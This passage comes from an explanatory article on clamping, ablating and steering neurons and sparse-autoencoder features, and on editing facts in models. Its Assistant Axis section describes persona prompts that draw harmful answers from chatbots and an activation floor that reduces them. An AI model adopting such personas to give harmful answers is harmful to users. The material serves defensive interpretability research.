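The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Natural inputs give activations of (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. Grant and colleagues added the difference between the class means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class B activations. The last two rows of the table show a different intervention, clamping r3 at zero.

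| Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first input, difference added | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second input, difference added | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, first input, r3 at 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 |
| A, second input, r3 at 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

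Adding the difference changes the network's answer from B to A on both B inputs. On the first input, it does so only by turning on unit 3, which is off for every natural input. An experimenter who looked only at the answer would conclude that the intervention had used the network's ordinary way of recognizing A.

Clamping r3 at zero also turns on unit 3. Since r3 is 1 on every natural input, it carries no information about the class, and clamping it at its mean would change nothing. Clamping it at zero raises the scores for A by 1, so r3 looks like a neuron that suppresses A. In an ordinary run, r3 acts as a bias that keeps unit 3 off, so this is a small case of spoofing.

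Grant and colleagues suggest checking whether the effect survives when we move the changed activations to the nearest mixture of natural class-A activations. The effect on the first B input doesn't survive, which fits their diagnosis. But the nearest mixture here is the mean of class A, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores zero, so the network doesn't classify even the average A as an A. The effect on the second B input therefore also fails the check, although it went through unit 1, which natural A inputs use. Recording which units turn on separates the two cases better.

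#### Is every unnatural state a problem?

Some unnatural states are harmless. If the next layer's weights cancel a change, that layer computes the same result as before. If only the sign of an activation matters later, we can change its size freely. But a change that doesn't affect the final output may still alter the layers in between, so a claim about one of those layers could be wrong even if a claim about the output is not.

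The change may also have an effect only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues added a context signal to their network. In an ordinary run, the signal can't change the answer to class C while it is below 1, but after the intervention it does so above 0.75. A test with a signal below 0.75 would have shown nothing unusual. No experiment can cover every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far the intervention moved the activations and testing it in several contexts.

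For distributed alignment search, Grant and colleagues also added a training penalty on the difference between the changed activations and natural ones with the same values of the hypothesized variables. On artificial data, training with this penalty alone reduced a measure of the difference from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering accuracy. They caution that a smaller difference makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out. An ordinary clamp has no direction to train, so the nearest equivalent is to choose a constant close to the neuron's usual values on similar inputs.

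### Controls for an ablation study

A sound study reports the following, or explains why it can't:

- The exact clamp, including the token positions it covers, and the result with at least one other replacement value.
- The intact score and the score from guessing. Gemma-2-2B scored 51% on the true-or-false task before any ablation, so it had almost no accuracy above chance to lose.
- The damage from ablating random units of the same number and type. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* subtracts the accuracy after the chosen ablation from the accuracy after the random one, and divides by the intact accuracy.
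- The effect on other tasks, including unrelated ones, and on separate classes or kinds of sentence where an average could hide the damage.
- Results on inputs that played no part in choosing the neurons, with a correction for the number of neurons tested. If 1,000 irrelevant neurons each have a 5% chance of passing the test, about 50 will appear to matter.
- Joint ablations with the neurons most likely to compensate, before any claim that a neuron is irrelevant.
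- A test of sufficiency, if the study claims that the neurons perform the behaviour and not only that the network needs them.
- How far the clamp moves later activations from their normal range, and whether it turns on units that are otherwise silent on such inputs.
- Networks trained from other random seeds, or trained without the property in question, if the claim is about what networks need to learn.

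## Can holding a neuron at a chosen value control what a model does?

Holding a neuron at a chosen value can control some of a model's behaviours. Researchers have changed the tone of generated reviews, the destination of an agent in a maze and the speed of synthetic speech by fixing one or a few internal values. The control is usually partial. The change has to be large enough to have a visible effect but small enough not to ruin the output, and the range that works differs between neurons and between models.

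### The sentiment neuron

A well-known early example is the sentiment neuron. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels marking the reviews as positive or negative. The network was a single-layer multiplicative LSTM with 4,096 units.

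The researchers found this neuron by accident while testing whether the network's internal state was useful for other tasks. They fitted a linear classifier to judge a text's sentiment from the network's 4,096 unit values at the end of the text. They added an L1 penalty, which penalizes the absolute size of each weight and drives most weights to zero. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the resulting classifier used surprisingly few units, and one of them contained almost all of the signal. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier with access to all 4,096 units.

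This accuracy shows that we can read sentiment from the unit, but not that the network uses the unit when it generates text. To test whether it does, Radford and colleagues fixed the unit at 1 or −1 at every step while the network generated reviews. With the unit at 1, the samples were mostly enthusiastic, such as one that began "Best hammock ever!" With the unit at −1, most were complaints about missing, broken or badly fitting products.

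OpenAI described the unit as a "direct dial" for sentiment, but its control was imprecise. One of the negative samples began "Great little item" before complaining that it was hard to attach to a crib. OpenAI published a handful of random samples for each setting and didn't count how often the sentiment matched, so the evidence clearly shows that the unit influences sentiment, but not how reliably.

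### One activation in a maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) redirected an agent by changing a single number. A convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters chooses the agent's moves through a maze. During training, the goal was a piece of cheese that was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

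About halfway through, the network has 128 feature maps of 16 × 16 activations, or 32,768 activations in total. The researchers found eleven maps with positive activations at the location of the cheese. Each position in a map corresponds to a place in the maze, so they could choose a destination by choosing which activation to set. When they set only one activation in one of these maps to +5.5, the agent often went to the matching place and ignored the real cheese. Clamping the whole map at one constant couldn't have done this, because the map would no longer have marked any particular place.

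They measured control as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the direct path from the start to the target. For moves with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, this is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Over all the squares of 13 × 13 mazes, this measure averaged 0.647 when they set one activation in one map, and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the eleven maps. At 0.647 per move, an agent would complete a ten-move path without a wrong turn 1.3% of the time, and at 0.695, 2.6% of the time.

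Places far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of these interventions, which suggests that the network also represents the cheese's location outside the eleven maps. Mini and colleagues tuned the size of the change by hand, so the value +5.5 is specific to this network.

### Clamping a sparse-autoencoder feature

Many concepts in a large language model don't have a neuron of their own. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search for features that represent concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. They compared a sample of these features with every neuron in earlier layers. For 82% of the sampled features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with them.

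A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder computes a large number of feature activations from the residual stream vector x:

f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

The decoder then reconstructs x as a weighted sum of directions, one for each feature:

x̂ = d_0 + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …

Training favours accurate reconstruction with few active features. The three autoencoders in *Scaling Monosemanticity* had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active at an average token. Their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in x, so a substantial part could be missing. Clamping a feature therefore takes several steps:

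1. Run the model up to the chosen layer and record x.
2. Encode x to obtain the feature activations.
3. Decode them to obtain x̂, and keep the unexplained remainder, x − x̂.
4. Set the chosen feature f_j to the constant c and decode again.
5. Add the remainder back.
6. Put the result in place of x and run the later layers.

Templeton and colleagues did this at every token. Without step 5, the model would also lose everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and we couldn't separate that loss from the effect of the clamp.

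Because the other features and the remainder stay the same, the new vector is

x′ = x + (c − f_j) d_j

Clamping a feature shifts x in the same way as clamping an MLP neuron, but along the feature's direction instead of the neuron's output weights. Suppose x = (5, 2), the reconstruction is (4.5, 2.2), and the feature has activation 2 and direction (0.6, 0.8), so the remainder is (0.5, −0.2). Clamping the feature at 10 changes the reconstruction to (9.3, 8.6), and adding the remainder gives (9.8, 8.4). Adding 8 × (0.6, 0.8) directly to x gives the same result.

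Unlike a clamped neuron, a clamped feature has the value c only in the decoder. If we encoded x′ again, the feature's activation would generally not be c, because the encoder and decoder have separate weights. We can also set c to a negative value, although the encoder never outputs one.

#### What the clamps did

The table gives some published examples. Each clamped value is a multiple of the feature's highest activation in the autoencoder's training data.

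| Feature | Clamped at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 × maximum | The model claimed to be the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5 × maximum | The model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise didn't |
| Errors in code | 3 × maximum | The model made up an error message for correct code |
| Errors in code | −5 × maximum | For faulty code, the model gave the output of a version without the bug |
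| Addition | 5 × maximum | For code that multiplied 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and said the code returned a sum |

All of these values are outside the range seen in ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues report that they typically needed such values to get interesting results. They mostly used values between −10 and 10 times the maximum. At around ±100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. They suspect they needed large values because they changed only one feature, whereas several related features would normally be active together.

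These examples are good evidence of what the features represent. The researchers had worked out each feature's meaning from the texts that activate it, and clamping it then produced matching behaviour in unrelated texts. The examples are weaker evidence of how much the model relies on the feature in ordinary use, because later layers may respond differently to ten times the highest normal value than to values in the normal range. The examples were also selected, and no success rate across prompts is given.

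The researchers also compared clamping features with a simpler method, adding the difference between average activations on a few contrasting texts. Across seven cases, the simpler method worked about as well as clamping in two and produced no useful changes in five. But the researchers chose these cases because clamping had already worked, and they note that the simpler method might do as well or better with more texts.

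### Clamping, adding and multiplying

Someone who wants a neuron to have more influence can also add a fixed amount to its activation or multiply it. These methods can agree at one activation and differ at others:

| Ordinary activation | Clamped at 4 | 2 added | Multiplied by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

Clamping a neuron with activation a to a target value c changes its activation by c − a. This change shrinks to zero as a approaches c and is negative when a is above c, whereas adding a constant changes the activation by the same amount every time. Multiplying by a factor greater than 1 moves active neurons further from zero and leaves inactive ones at zero.

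Applying the same clamp again changes nothing, since the activation is already 4. Adding 2 again gives 4, 6 and 9, and doubling again gives 0, 8 and 20. Adding also preserves the differences in activation between inputs, which a clamp removes.

#### Speaking rate

The difference between adding and clamping matters most when a model generates a long sequence, because each altered output becomes part of the input to the next step. In *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*, Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026) tested both methods in three text-to-speech systems that generate speech one token at a time and imitate a voice from a reference recording.

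They took 500 recordings and made a faster and a slower copy of each without changing the pitch. They ran all the copies through each system and recorded the activations in one block near the middle. Let v be the direction from the average slow activation to the average fast one, scaled to length one, and let m be the average for the original recordings. The position of an activation vector h along the speed direction is then

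s(h) = (h − m) · v

If Δ is half the distance between the slow and fast averages, the two methods are

adding: h′ = h + kΔ v

clamping: h′ = h + (kΔ − s(h)) v

where k is the chosen strength. As with removing a direction, this holds a combination of neurons at a constant rather than one neuron. The next table gives the results for k = −2, a strong slowdown. Word errors are the percentage of words that a speech recognizer got wrong compared with the intended text.

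| System | Method | Words per second | Word errors | Never finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | None | 3.54 | 6.6% | 0% |
| | Adding | 0.56 | 86.1% | 92% |
| | Clamping | 2.14 | 8.6% | 0% |
| MOSS-TTS | None | 3.48 | 13.5% | 0% |
| | Adding | 0.67 | 40.6% | 25% |
| | Clamping | 2.05 | 9.1% | 0% |
| CosyVoice2 | None | 3.44 | 7.3% | 0% |
| | Adding | 2.13 | 55.3% | 0% |
| | Clamping | 2.46 | 16.2% | 0% |

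Verdini and colleagues attribute the failures to accumulation. Each new token depends on speech that the intervention has already slowed, and adding keeps slowing the speech even when it is slow enough. An experiment with one very long sentence in Qwen3-TTS supports this explanation. At k = 2, adding made the speech accelerate throughout the sentence, while with clamping it reached a faster rate within a few words and stayed there.

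At moderate speeds, clamping has no such advantage. Here the researchers adjusted k separately for each method, aiming for 0.75 or 1.25 times the ordinary rate. The table gives the rate achieved, followed by the word errors.

| System | Target | Adding | Clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | 0.75 | 0.85, 0.6% | 0.74, 0.7% |
| MOSS-TTS | 0.75 | 0.79, 5.0% | 0.72, 8.5% |
| CosyVoice2 | 0.75 | 0.72, 1.1% | 0.73, 1.7% |
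| Qwen3-TTS | 1.25 | 1.30, 0.7% | 1.25, 0.7% |
| MOSS-TTS | 1.25 | 1.32, 11.2% | 1.24, 5.9% |
| CosyVoice2 | 1.25 | 1.16, 4.1% | 1.23, 17.6% |

Adding caused fewer errors than clamping in four of the six comparisons and the same number in one. Part of this advantage comes from adding having a weaker effect, because in two of those four cases (Qwen3-TTS at 0.75 and CosyVoice2 at 1.25) it never reached the target at any strength. Still, clamping made CosyVoice2 noticeably less intelligible at the faster rate. This also happened on a public test set of 1,088 sentences, where the error rate was 17.6% with clamping and 4.2% with adding.

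Clamping changed the speech rate only in a band of middle blocks, even though a simple classifier could distinguish slow from fast speech at almost every depth. A classifier's success at a given layer therefore doesn't reliably predict whether clamping there will work.

It's unclear how far the method extends beyond speaking rate. Speeding up a recording changes little besides its tempo, which gives a clean direction to clamp. Verdini and colleagues point out that properties such as emotion have no equally clean transformation.

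#### Emotion

In *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026) tried to control emotion by intervening on individual neurons. They gave the models a neutral recording and an instruction to repeat it in a happy, angry, sad or surprised voice. Using only successful conversions, they chose for each emotion the 0.5% of MLP neurons whose activation rate for that emotion most exceeded their rate for the next-highest emotion.

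The models have gated MLPs, and the experimenters changed the gate value g in four ways:

- multiplying: g′ = (1 + α) g
- adding: g′ = g + α
- setting a floor: g′ = max(g, α)
- zeroing: g′ = 0

Multiplying worked best in the comparison of methods, which used Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Setting a floor and adding both helped with some emotions, such as sadness, but not consistently. Zeroing the neurons for an emotion made that emotion less likely, which is evidence that the model normally uses them.

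The result doesn't show that multiplying is better in general. The comparison covered one model, and the researchers chose a separate α for each method, which made the strengths only roughly comparable. The gates may also have put adding and floors at a disadvantage. When g is near zero, the neuron contributes almost nothing, and doubling g doesn't change that. Adding to g or imposing a floor opens the gate and lets the ungated sum through at tokens where the model normally blocks it. Within each method, the researchers also used the same α for all the selected neurons, whatever their usual activation.

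The next table shows the effect of larger multipliers. A speech emotion classifier and a larger audio-language model each checked whether the output had the intended emotion. Without intervention, the classifier detected it in 25.1% of outputs and the audio-language model in 11.9%, and the word error rate was 19.0%.

| Gates multiplied by | Change, first judge | Change, second judge | Word errors |
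|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +0.8 points | +0.4 points | 19.3% |
| 1.5 | +2.0 points | +1.1 points | 20.7% |
| 2 | +4.3 points | +3.6 points | 29.7% |
| 3 | +8.9 points | +20.7 points | 203.7% |

The error rate can exceed 100% because it also counts added words. At the highest setting, the output often had the right emotion but no longer the right text, even though an automatic measure of how natural it sounded hardly changed. At a factor of 2, twenty listeners chose the altered version as the better match for the intended emotion 62% of the time and the original 27% of the time. Doubling randomly chosen neurons instead raised the judges' scores by only 0.5 and 0.0 points.

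### Floors and limits on a range

A floor raises an activation to a minimum if it is below that minimum, and a ceiling lowers an activation to a maximum if it is above that maximum. Setting both is the same as clipping. As with a clamp, applying a floor twice has the same effect as applying it once, but a floor preserves the activation's variation above the minimum. This makes a floor suitable when only abnormally low activations cause problems.

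Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a floor to keep chatbots in their usual role. They recorded activations while a model answered questions as its normal self and while it played 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. They then subtracted the average for the characters from the average for the normal assistant and called the resulting direction the assistant axis. In long conversations about a user's emotional troubles or AI self-awareness, activations tended to move away from the assistant end. The further a model's role was from that end, the more often it later gave harmful answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

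They call their intervention activation capping. If v is the direction, scaled to length one, and τ is the limit, the new activation vector is

h′ = h − v × min(v · h − τ, 0)

The formula sets a minimum of τ on the projection v · h, despite its name. Suppose τ is 5. If v · h is 7, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so the formula changes nothing. If v · h is 2, the smaller of −3 and 0 is −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the projection to 5.

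Lu and colleagues had to apply the floor in several neighbouring layers to get a useful effect. The best settings covered 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They set τ at the 25th percentile of projections in their recordings, which was also close to the average for ordinary assistant answers. The floor therefore probably affects many ordinary answers too, although mostly by small amounts.

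On 1,100 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers by giving the model a new persona, the floor reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%. Performance didn't fall on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without the floor, such prompts drew harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so many harmful answers remained even with it. The researchers chose the layers and the floor's value by comparing many settings on these same tests, so results on new prompts may be somewhat worse.

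The floor worked better here than in the emotion study, but the two interventions shared little besides the formula. Lu and colleagues set the floor for one direction at a value taken from the model's own activations, while Zhao and colleagues set a single floor for the gates of many different neurons.

### How strong should the intervention be?

In most of these studies, researchers found a suitable strength by trial and error. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, tried to predict it by comparing the size of a neuron's added contribution with the size of the residual stream, instead of using the same activation value for every neuron.

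Let r be the residual stream vector, v the neuron's vector of output weights, and t the amount by which we raise its activation. The stream becomes r + tv. For a clamp at c, the dose t is c − a, where a is the ordinary activation. Liu calls the ratio B = |r| / |v| the coherence budget. It is the dose at which the neuron's contribution becomes as long as the stream itself. The relative dose is

g = t / B = t|v| / |r|

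This scale differs from the dose in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, which is relative to a neuron's values on two paired statements.

Because later layers normalize the stream, its direction matters more than its length. For most neurons, v is almost at right angles to r before the intervention. The vectors r and tv then form the two short sides of a right triangle, and the new stream is the long side, with length √(|r|² + t²|v|²). The cosine of the angle θ between the new stream and v is the side along v divided by the long side:

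cos θ = t|v| / √(|r|² + t²|v|²) = g / √(1 + g²)

A cosine of 0 means the stream has no component along v, and 1 means it points entirely along v. If |r| is 100 and |v| is 2, the budget is 50. A dose of 25 gives a cosine of 0.45, a dose of 50 gives 0.71, and a dose of 100 gives 0.89. Liu found that measured values matched this formula to two decimal places in six models.

#### The control window

Liu defines two thresholds on this scale. The trigger is the cosine at which the behaviour changes, and the collapse ceiling is the cosine at which the output degenerates into repetition or scrambled text. Coherent control is possible when the trigger is below the ceiling.

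Holding one neuron in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B at a chosen value changes how the model completes sums of the form "a + b =". Comparing the model's answer with the correct sum and product shows whether it added or multiplied.

| Relative dose g | cos θ | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.31 | Below 0.30 | Adds |
| About 0.31 | 0.30 | Switches to multiplying |
| About 1.13 | 0.75 | Output begins to break down |
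| About 1.55 | 0.84 | Estimated collapse ceiling |

The estimated ceiling, above which the output may become nonsense, is about five times the dose that first changes the operation. An experimenter who tests only one very large value might therefore see nonsense and conclude that the neuron has no specific role. Clamping a neuron in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B switched the answer from English to Chinese on all 12 prompts tested. Language switching also starts at a dose near 0.3.

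The ceiling varies between models. For random neurons in five Qwen and Llama models, collapse occurred at an average relative dose of 1.37 to 1.65, depending on the model. In Gemma-3-4B, it occurred at 0.31, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.30. Liu attributes the lower ceiling to a residual stream whose length comes almost entirely from one dimension. A contribution that is small compared with the whole stream can therefore overwhelm the dimensions that do most of the computation. Gemma also normalizes the MLP's output before adding it to the stream, which keeps a single neuron's cosine at or below 0.19 however high we clamp it. Clamping a neuron in such a model is therefore not equivalent to adding its output vector directly to the stream.

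#### How well does the theory predict control?

The rule about the trigger and the ceiling is close to a definition, as Liu acknowledges, so the theory is useful only if it can predict the thresholds in advance. It predicts the ceiling better than the trigger. On fifteen neurons not used to develop the theory, the predicted ceiling was off by 0.14 on average, or by about 0.07 excluding those in the last fifth of the layers.

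The theory correctly predicted whether a neuron could control the behaviour at all for eleven of the fifteen neurons. Ten of the fifteen could, so always answering "yes" would have been right ten times. One extra correct prediction is very weak evidence that the theory can identify which neurons control the behaviour. All fifteen neurons were connected with refusal, so this test didn't cover language or arithmetic.

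Liu treats the error in the predicted ceiling as the main result and explains the four wrong predictions as special cases. In two of them, no dose that left the output coherent changed the behaviour. Liu counts these as a separate kind of failure, not as evidence against the law. This rule was in place before the test, but it reduces the number of results that could prove the theory wrong. The theory also relies on triggers measured for similar behaviours instead of a trigger calculated from the network's weights.

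#### Why gradients miss these neurons

The arithmetic neuron and the language neuron both ranked low by gradient score. The arithmetic neuron came last among 61 candidates for changing the arithmetic operation, and the language neuron was in the bottom few percent for its effect on the relevant output tokens.

According to Liu, a gradient score multiplies the slope of the output along the neuron's direction by the length of the neuron's output weight vector, so a neuron with large output weights can score highly. But a modest increase in such a neuron's activation is enough to make the output collapse.

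The more important reason is that very small changes to the controlling neurons have almost no effect on the output. Only larger changes affect it, through the response of later layers. Neuron u in the example network behaved similarly on input A.

A second-order score, which measures how the slope changes, ranked the arithmetic neuron first among the same 61 candidates. But in a Qwen model, a search of 200 neurons by this score picked out others that had no effect on the operation when tested. The comparison also covered only gradients at the ordinary activation, not methods that average gradients, such as EAP-IG. Liu looked for neurons whose activations differed most between contrasting prompts, rather than ranking them by gradient, and then tested the candidates at several doses.

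## Can clamping or ablation remove or correct what a model has learned?

Clamping or ablating neurons can make a model less likely to state a fact, but it rarely removes the fact completely, and holding a neuron at a constant value can't teach the model a new fact. To correct a fact, researchers usually change the model's weights instead. One recent method made 5,000 corrections in a row, but it also made some of the model's other answers worse.

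### What a successful edit has to do

Suppose we want a model to answer that the capital of Canada is Rome. Researchers often test with false facts like this, because the model is unlikely to have learned them already. The edit should pass several tests:

| Test | Prompt | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | "The capital of Canada is" | Rome |
| Generality | "Canada's capital is" | Rome |
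| Locality | "The capital of France is" | Paris, as before |
| Portability | "People in Canada's capital mostly speak" | Italian |
| Symmetry | "Rome is the capital of" | Canada |
| Durability | "The capital of Canada is", after further training | Rome |

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, proposed the symmetry test and a synonym test. In the synonym test, an edit to what a model says about treating a toothache should also change what it says about treating "tooth pain". An edit that passes the easy tests can still fail the harder ones. In earlier results they cite, editing methods scored about 90% on generality but only about 50% on portability.

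A locality score means little without the reliability score, because an edit that does nothing leaves every unrelated answer intact and so scores perfectly on locality. When the aim is to remove a fact, there is no new answer to look for, so we check whether the model still gives the old answer under any wording of the question, and whether that answer returns after further training.

### Run-time and stored edits

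We can apply an edit at run time by changing activations, or store it by changing the weights. We can switch a run-time edit off or limit it to certain prompts, but anyone who runs the same weights without our code gets the original model. A stored edit is part of every copy of the edited weights, and we need the old weights to undo it.

Many run-time edits can be reproduced exactly by changing the model's stored parameters. For an MLP neuron, clamping the activation to zero on every token is the same as deleting the neuron's output weights, doubling the activation is the same as doubling those weights, and a clamp at any other constant can be folded into a bias. Clamping a sparse-autoencoder feature generally has no such equivalent, because the encoder has to run at each token to calculate how far to shift the residual stream.

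Further training can overwrite a stored edit directly. If we keep a neuron clamped, training can't change its value, but it can change other neurons until they compensate for the clamp.

### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks in text. They used 27,738 facts, such as the capital of Ireland, and worded the prompt for each fact in several ways.

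For each prompt, they gave every MLP neuron an attribution score. Let P(v) be the probability of the right answer when neuron j is held at v, and let a_j be its ordinary activation. The score adds up the gradient as the neuron's value rises from 0 to a_j:

score = a_j × ∫₀¹ P′(t × a_j) dt = P(a_j) − P(0)

The second equality follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, so the score, as defined, is the probability lost when we clamp that neuron alone at zero. If the right answer has a probability of 0.50 in the ordinary run and 0.42 under the clamp, the score is 0.08. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps. Like any test of one neuron at a time, the score misses neurons that can stand in for each other.

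They kept the neurons that scored more than 20% of the highest score on a prompt, then discarded any that passed this cutoff on fewer than 70% of the prompts for the same fact, to remove neurons that respond to wording or grammar. They raised or lowered the 70% threshold until facts had between two and five neurons on average, so the small average of 4.13 neurons per fact is partly a result of the settings. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, and facts with different relations shared almost none.

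Clamping a fact's neurons at zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen for high activation had almost no effect. Some loss from clamping was expected, because the score used to choose the fact's neurons already measures the effect of zeroing each one. The doubling result is more informative, as is a test on web text. In that test, the neurons' activation averaged 0.485 on texts that mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and about zero on texts that mentioned only the first part.

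These are relative changes. If the right answer started with a probability of 60%, a 29% fall would leave it at about 43%, and it could still be the model's first choice. When Niu and colleagues re-examined the method, they found that editing the neurons shifted probabilities but had little effect on which answer came first.

#### Are they about knowledge?

Niu and colleagues also applied the method to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron shared by "this" and "that" and another shared by "these" and "those". Suppressing these neurons changed the words' probabilities, much as suppressing knowledge neurons had for facts. They conclude that MLP layers store patterns of which words follow which, and that these patterns are not knowledge. ROME, a method that edits MLP weights, also failed their tests for symmetry and synonyms.

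The grammar result shows that the method isn't specific to facts. The failures of symmetry are harder to interpret. A model could store a fact separately in each direction, in which case the edit changed only one of two copies. Whether we call the result knowledge then depends on how much consistency we require. Either way, someone who wants to correct a model can't assume that an edit in one direction also changes the other.

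Estimates of how many neurons a fact involves also vary widely. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Editing Memories Through Few Targeted Neurons*, put the number at about 1% of a model's neurons. In BERT, that would be about 370 neurons instead of four, though the two figures are based on different criteria. The researchers also found that facts with similar relations share many of these neurons, so editing one country's capital may damage what the model has learned about other capitals. To address this, they fine-tune only the neurons that contribute most to the fact, on training data that includes other examples of the same relation.

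### Why a constant can't store a new fact

A neuron can change the answer to one question without affecting the others only if it contributes differently to different prompts. A clamped neuron adds the same vector every time. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on prompts about Canada's capital and 0 on prompts about France's, and each unit of activation adds 1 to the logit of "Ottawa". The rest of the network gives "Ottawa", "Rome" and "Paris" logits of 1, 0 and 2 for Canada, and 0, 0 and 3 for France. The table lists the logits in that order.

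| Change to the neuron | Canada | France |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 0, 2: Ottawa | 0, 0, 3: Paris |
| Held at 0 | 1, 0, 2: Paris | 0, 0, 3: Paris |
| Held at 4 | 5, 0, 2: Ottawa | 4, 0, 3: Ottawa |
| Output weight moved from "Ottawa" to "Rome" | 1, 4, 2: Rome | 0, 0, 3: Paris |

Holding the neuron at zero removes the right answer, but the rest of the network determines what replaces it. Holding it at 4 keeps the right answer for Canada but not for France. No constant produces "Rome", because the neuron's output weights don't make that answer more likely. If they did, a high enough constant would push the model toward "Rome" on both prompts.

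Changing a neuron's output weights changes its contribution by a_j(x) × (new weights − old weights), where a_j(x) is the neuron's activation on input x. The change is large when the neuron is active and zero when it is inactive, so the new answer applies only to inputs that activate the neuron. The edit will also affect any unrelated prompts that activate it, and such prompts are common when neurons have several functions.

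Clamping a neuron to a constant can still have different effects on different prompts, because later layers combine the constant with the rest of the input. For example, clamping the arithmetic neuron in Llama-3.1-8B made the model multiply the numbers in the prompt instead of adding them. But the clamp only selected an operation that the network had already learned.

### Repairing code with one neuron

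*Neuron Patching* (Gu, Aleti and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of weight change to correct language models that write code. To compute the Manhattan distance with SciPy, a scientific computing library, one model called "manhattan" instead of the correct function, "cityblock". After the repair, the model used "cityblock" for the Manhattan distance and still used "chebyshev" for the Chebyshev distance. It also used "cityblock" when asked for the workload of a forklift, which the context had explained was a Manhattan distance.

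Their method, MENT, starts from a wrong token and the token that should replace it:

1. Use gradients to find the neurons that contribute most to the wrong token.
2. Estimate the direction in the residual stream that leads from the wrong token to the right one at that layer. Call it d, after rescaling.
3. Replace a neuron's weight vector w with (w + αd) / (1 + α), where α sets the strength of the change.
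4. Try this on ten candidate neurons and keep the change that most improves the right token's position.
5. Repeat if necessary, up to five neurons, and restore the original weights if the right token still isn't first.

Step 3 effectively turns the vector that the neuron adds to the stream so that it points more toward the correct token. The neuron responds to its input as before.

Gu and colleagues compared MENT with an adapted version of the knowledge neuron method that doubles activations. The table gives the percentage of correct tokens for three models on two tasks, writing lines of Python and writing shell commands.

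| Model | Task | Unedited | Activations doubled | MENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2B | Python | 76.2 | 77.9 | 87.0 |
| | Shell | 51.3 | 53.8 | 68.9 |
| StarCoder2-3B | Python | 81.0 | 82.8 | 93.5 |
| | Shell | 61.9 | 65.3 | 86.1 |
| CodeLlama-7B | Python | 77.3 | 79.7 | 88.5 |
| | Shell | 58.0 | 62.4 | 80.9 |

MENT needed one neuron per corrected error on average, and doubling needed about two. But these scores come from the same examples used to make the corrections, so they measure only reliability.

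A separate benchmark of 450 errors tested whether edits carried over to related prompts (generality) and left unrelated ones unchanged (locality). MENT corrected all 450 errors in each model, while doubling corrected none in two of the models and eight in the third. On related prompts, the right token should also have ranked first, but MENT left it an average of 1.5 to 3 places from the original top token, depending on the model. Without an effective edit, the gap was about 4 to 7 places, so MENT generalized partially. It also had clear side effects. On unrelated prompts, the token's rank should have stayed the same, but it moved by 2.2 to 4.8 places. In one shell command, a repair to one part of the line made the model get a token elsewhere wrong that it had previously gotten right.

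Gu and colleagues also tried the method with random scores in place of the gradients in step 1. This also corrected all 450 errors, but it had almost no effect on related or unrelated prompts. Correcting the error on one prompt is therefore no evidence that the edited neuron caused it. The gradient scores seem mainly to help the correction carry over to similar prompts.

### Thousands of edits

A model in use may need many corrections over time, and the damage from each can add up. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Edit Less, Achieve More*, tried to limit this damage by changing only the weights of selected neurons. Their method, NMKE, builds on AlphaEdit, which changes the output weights of whole MLP layers while trying to avoid directions that matter for existing knowledge.

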